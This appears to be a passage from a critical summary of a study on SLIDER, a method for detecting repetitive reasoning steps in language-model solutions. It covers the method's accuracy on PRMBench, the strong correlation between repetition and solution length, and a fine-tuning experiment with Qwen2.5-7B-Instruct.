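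SLIDER outperformed two alternatives on PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators have marked redundant steps, but it still made many errors. It classified 61.9% of the steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for a measure of text similarity and 48.4% for one based on the model's uncertainty about the next token.

The number of repetitive steps in a solution also correlated strongly with its length. On GSM8K, the rank correlations were 0.95 for a DeepSeek model, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Some of this correlation is automatic because longer solutions have more steps that could count as repetitive. Averaging over groups of solutions with similar lengths also makes the correlation stronger. The share of repetitive steps would be more informative than their number.

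In a final experiment, Halder and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions to the same 1,000 problems, varying how repetitive the solutions were from copy to copy. Copies trained on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter ones, and accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%. Because repetition and length are closely related, choosing the shorter solution to each problem might have worked just as well. Comparing the two rules on solutions of equal length would show whether the decomposition adds anything.
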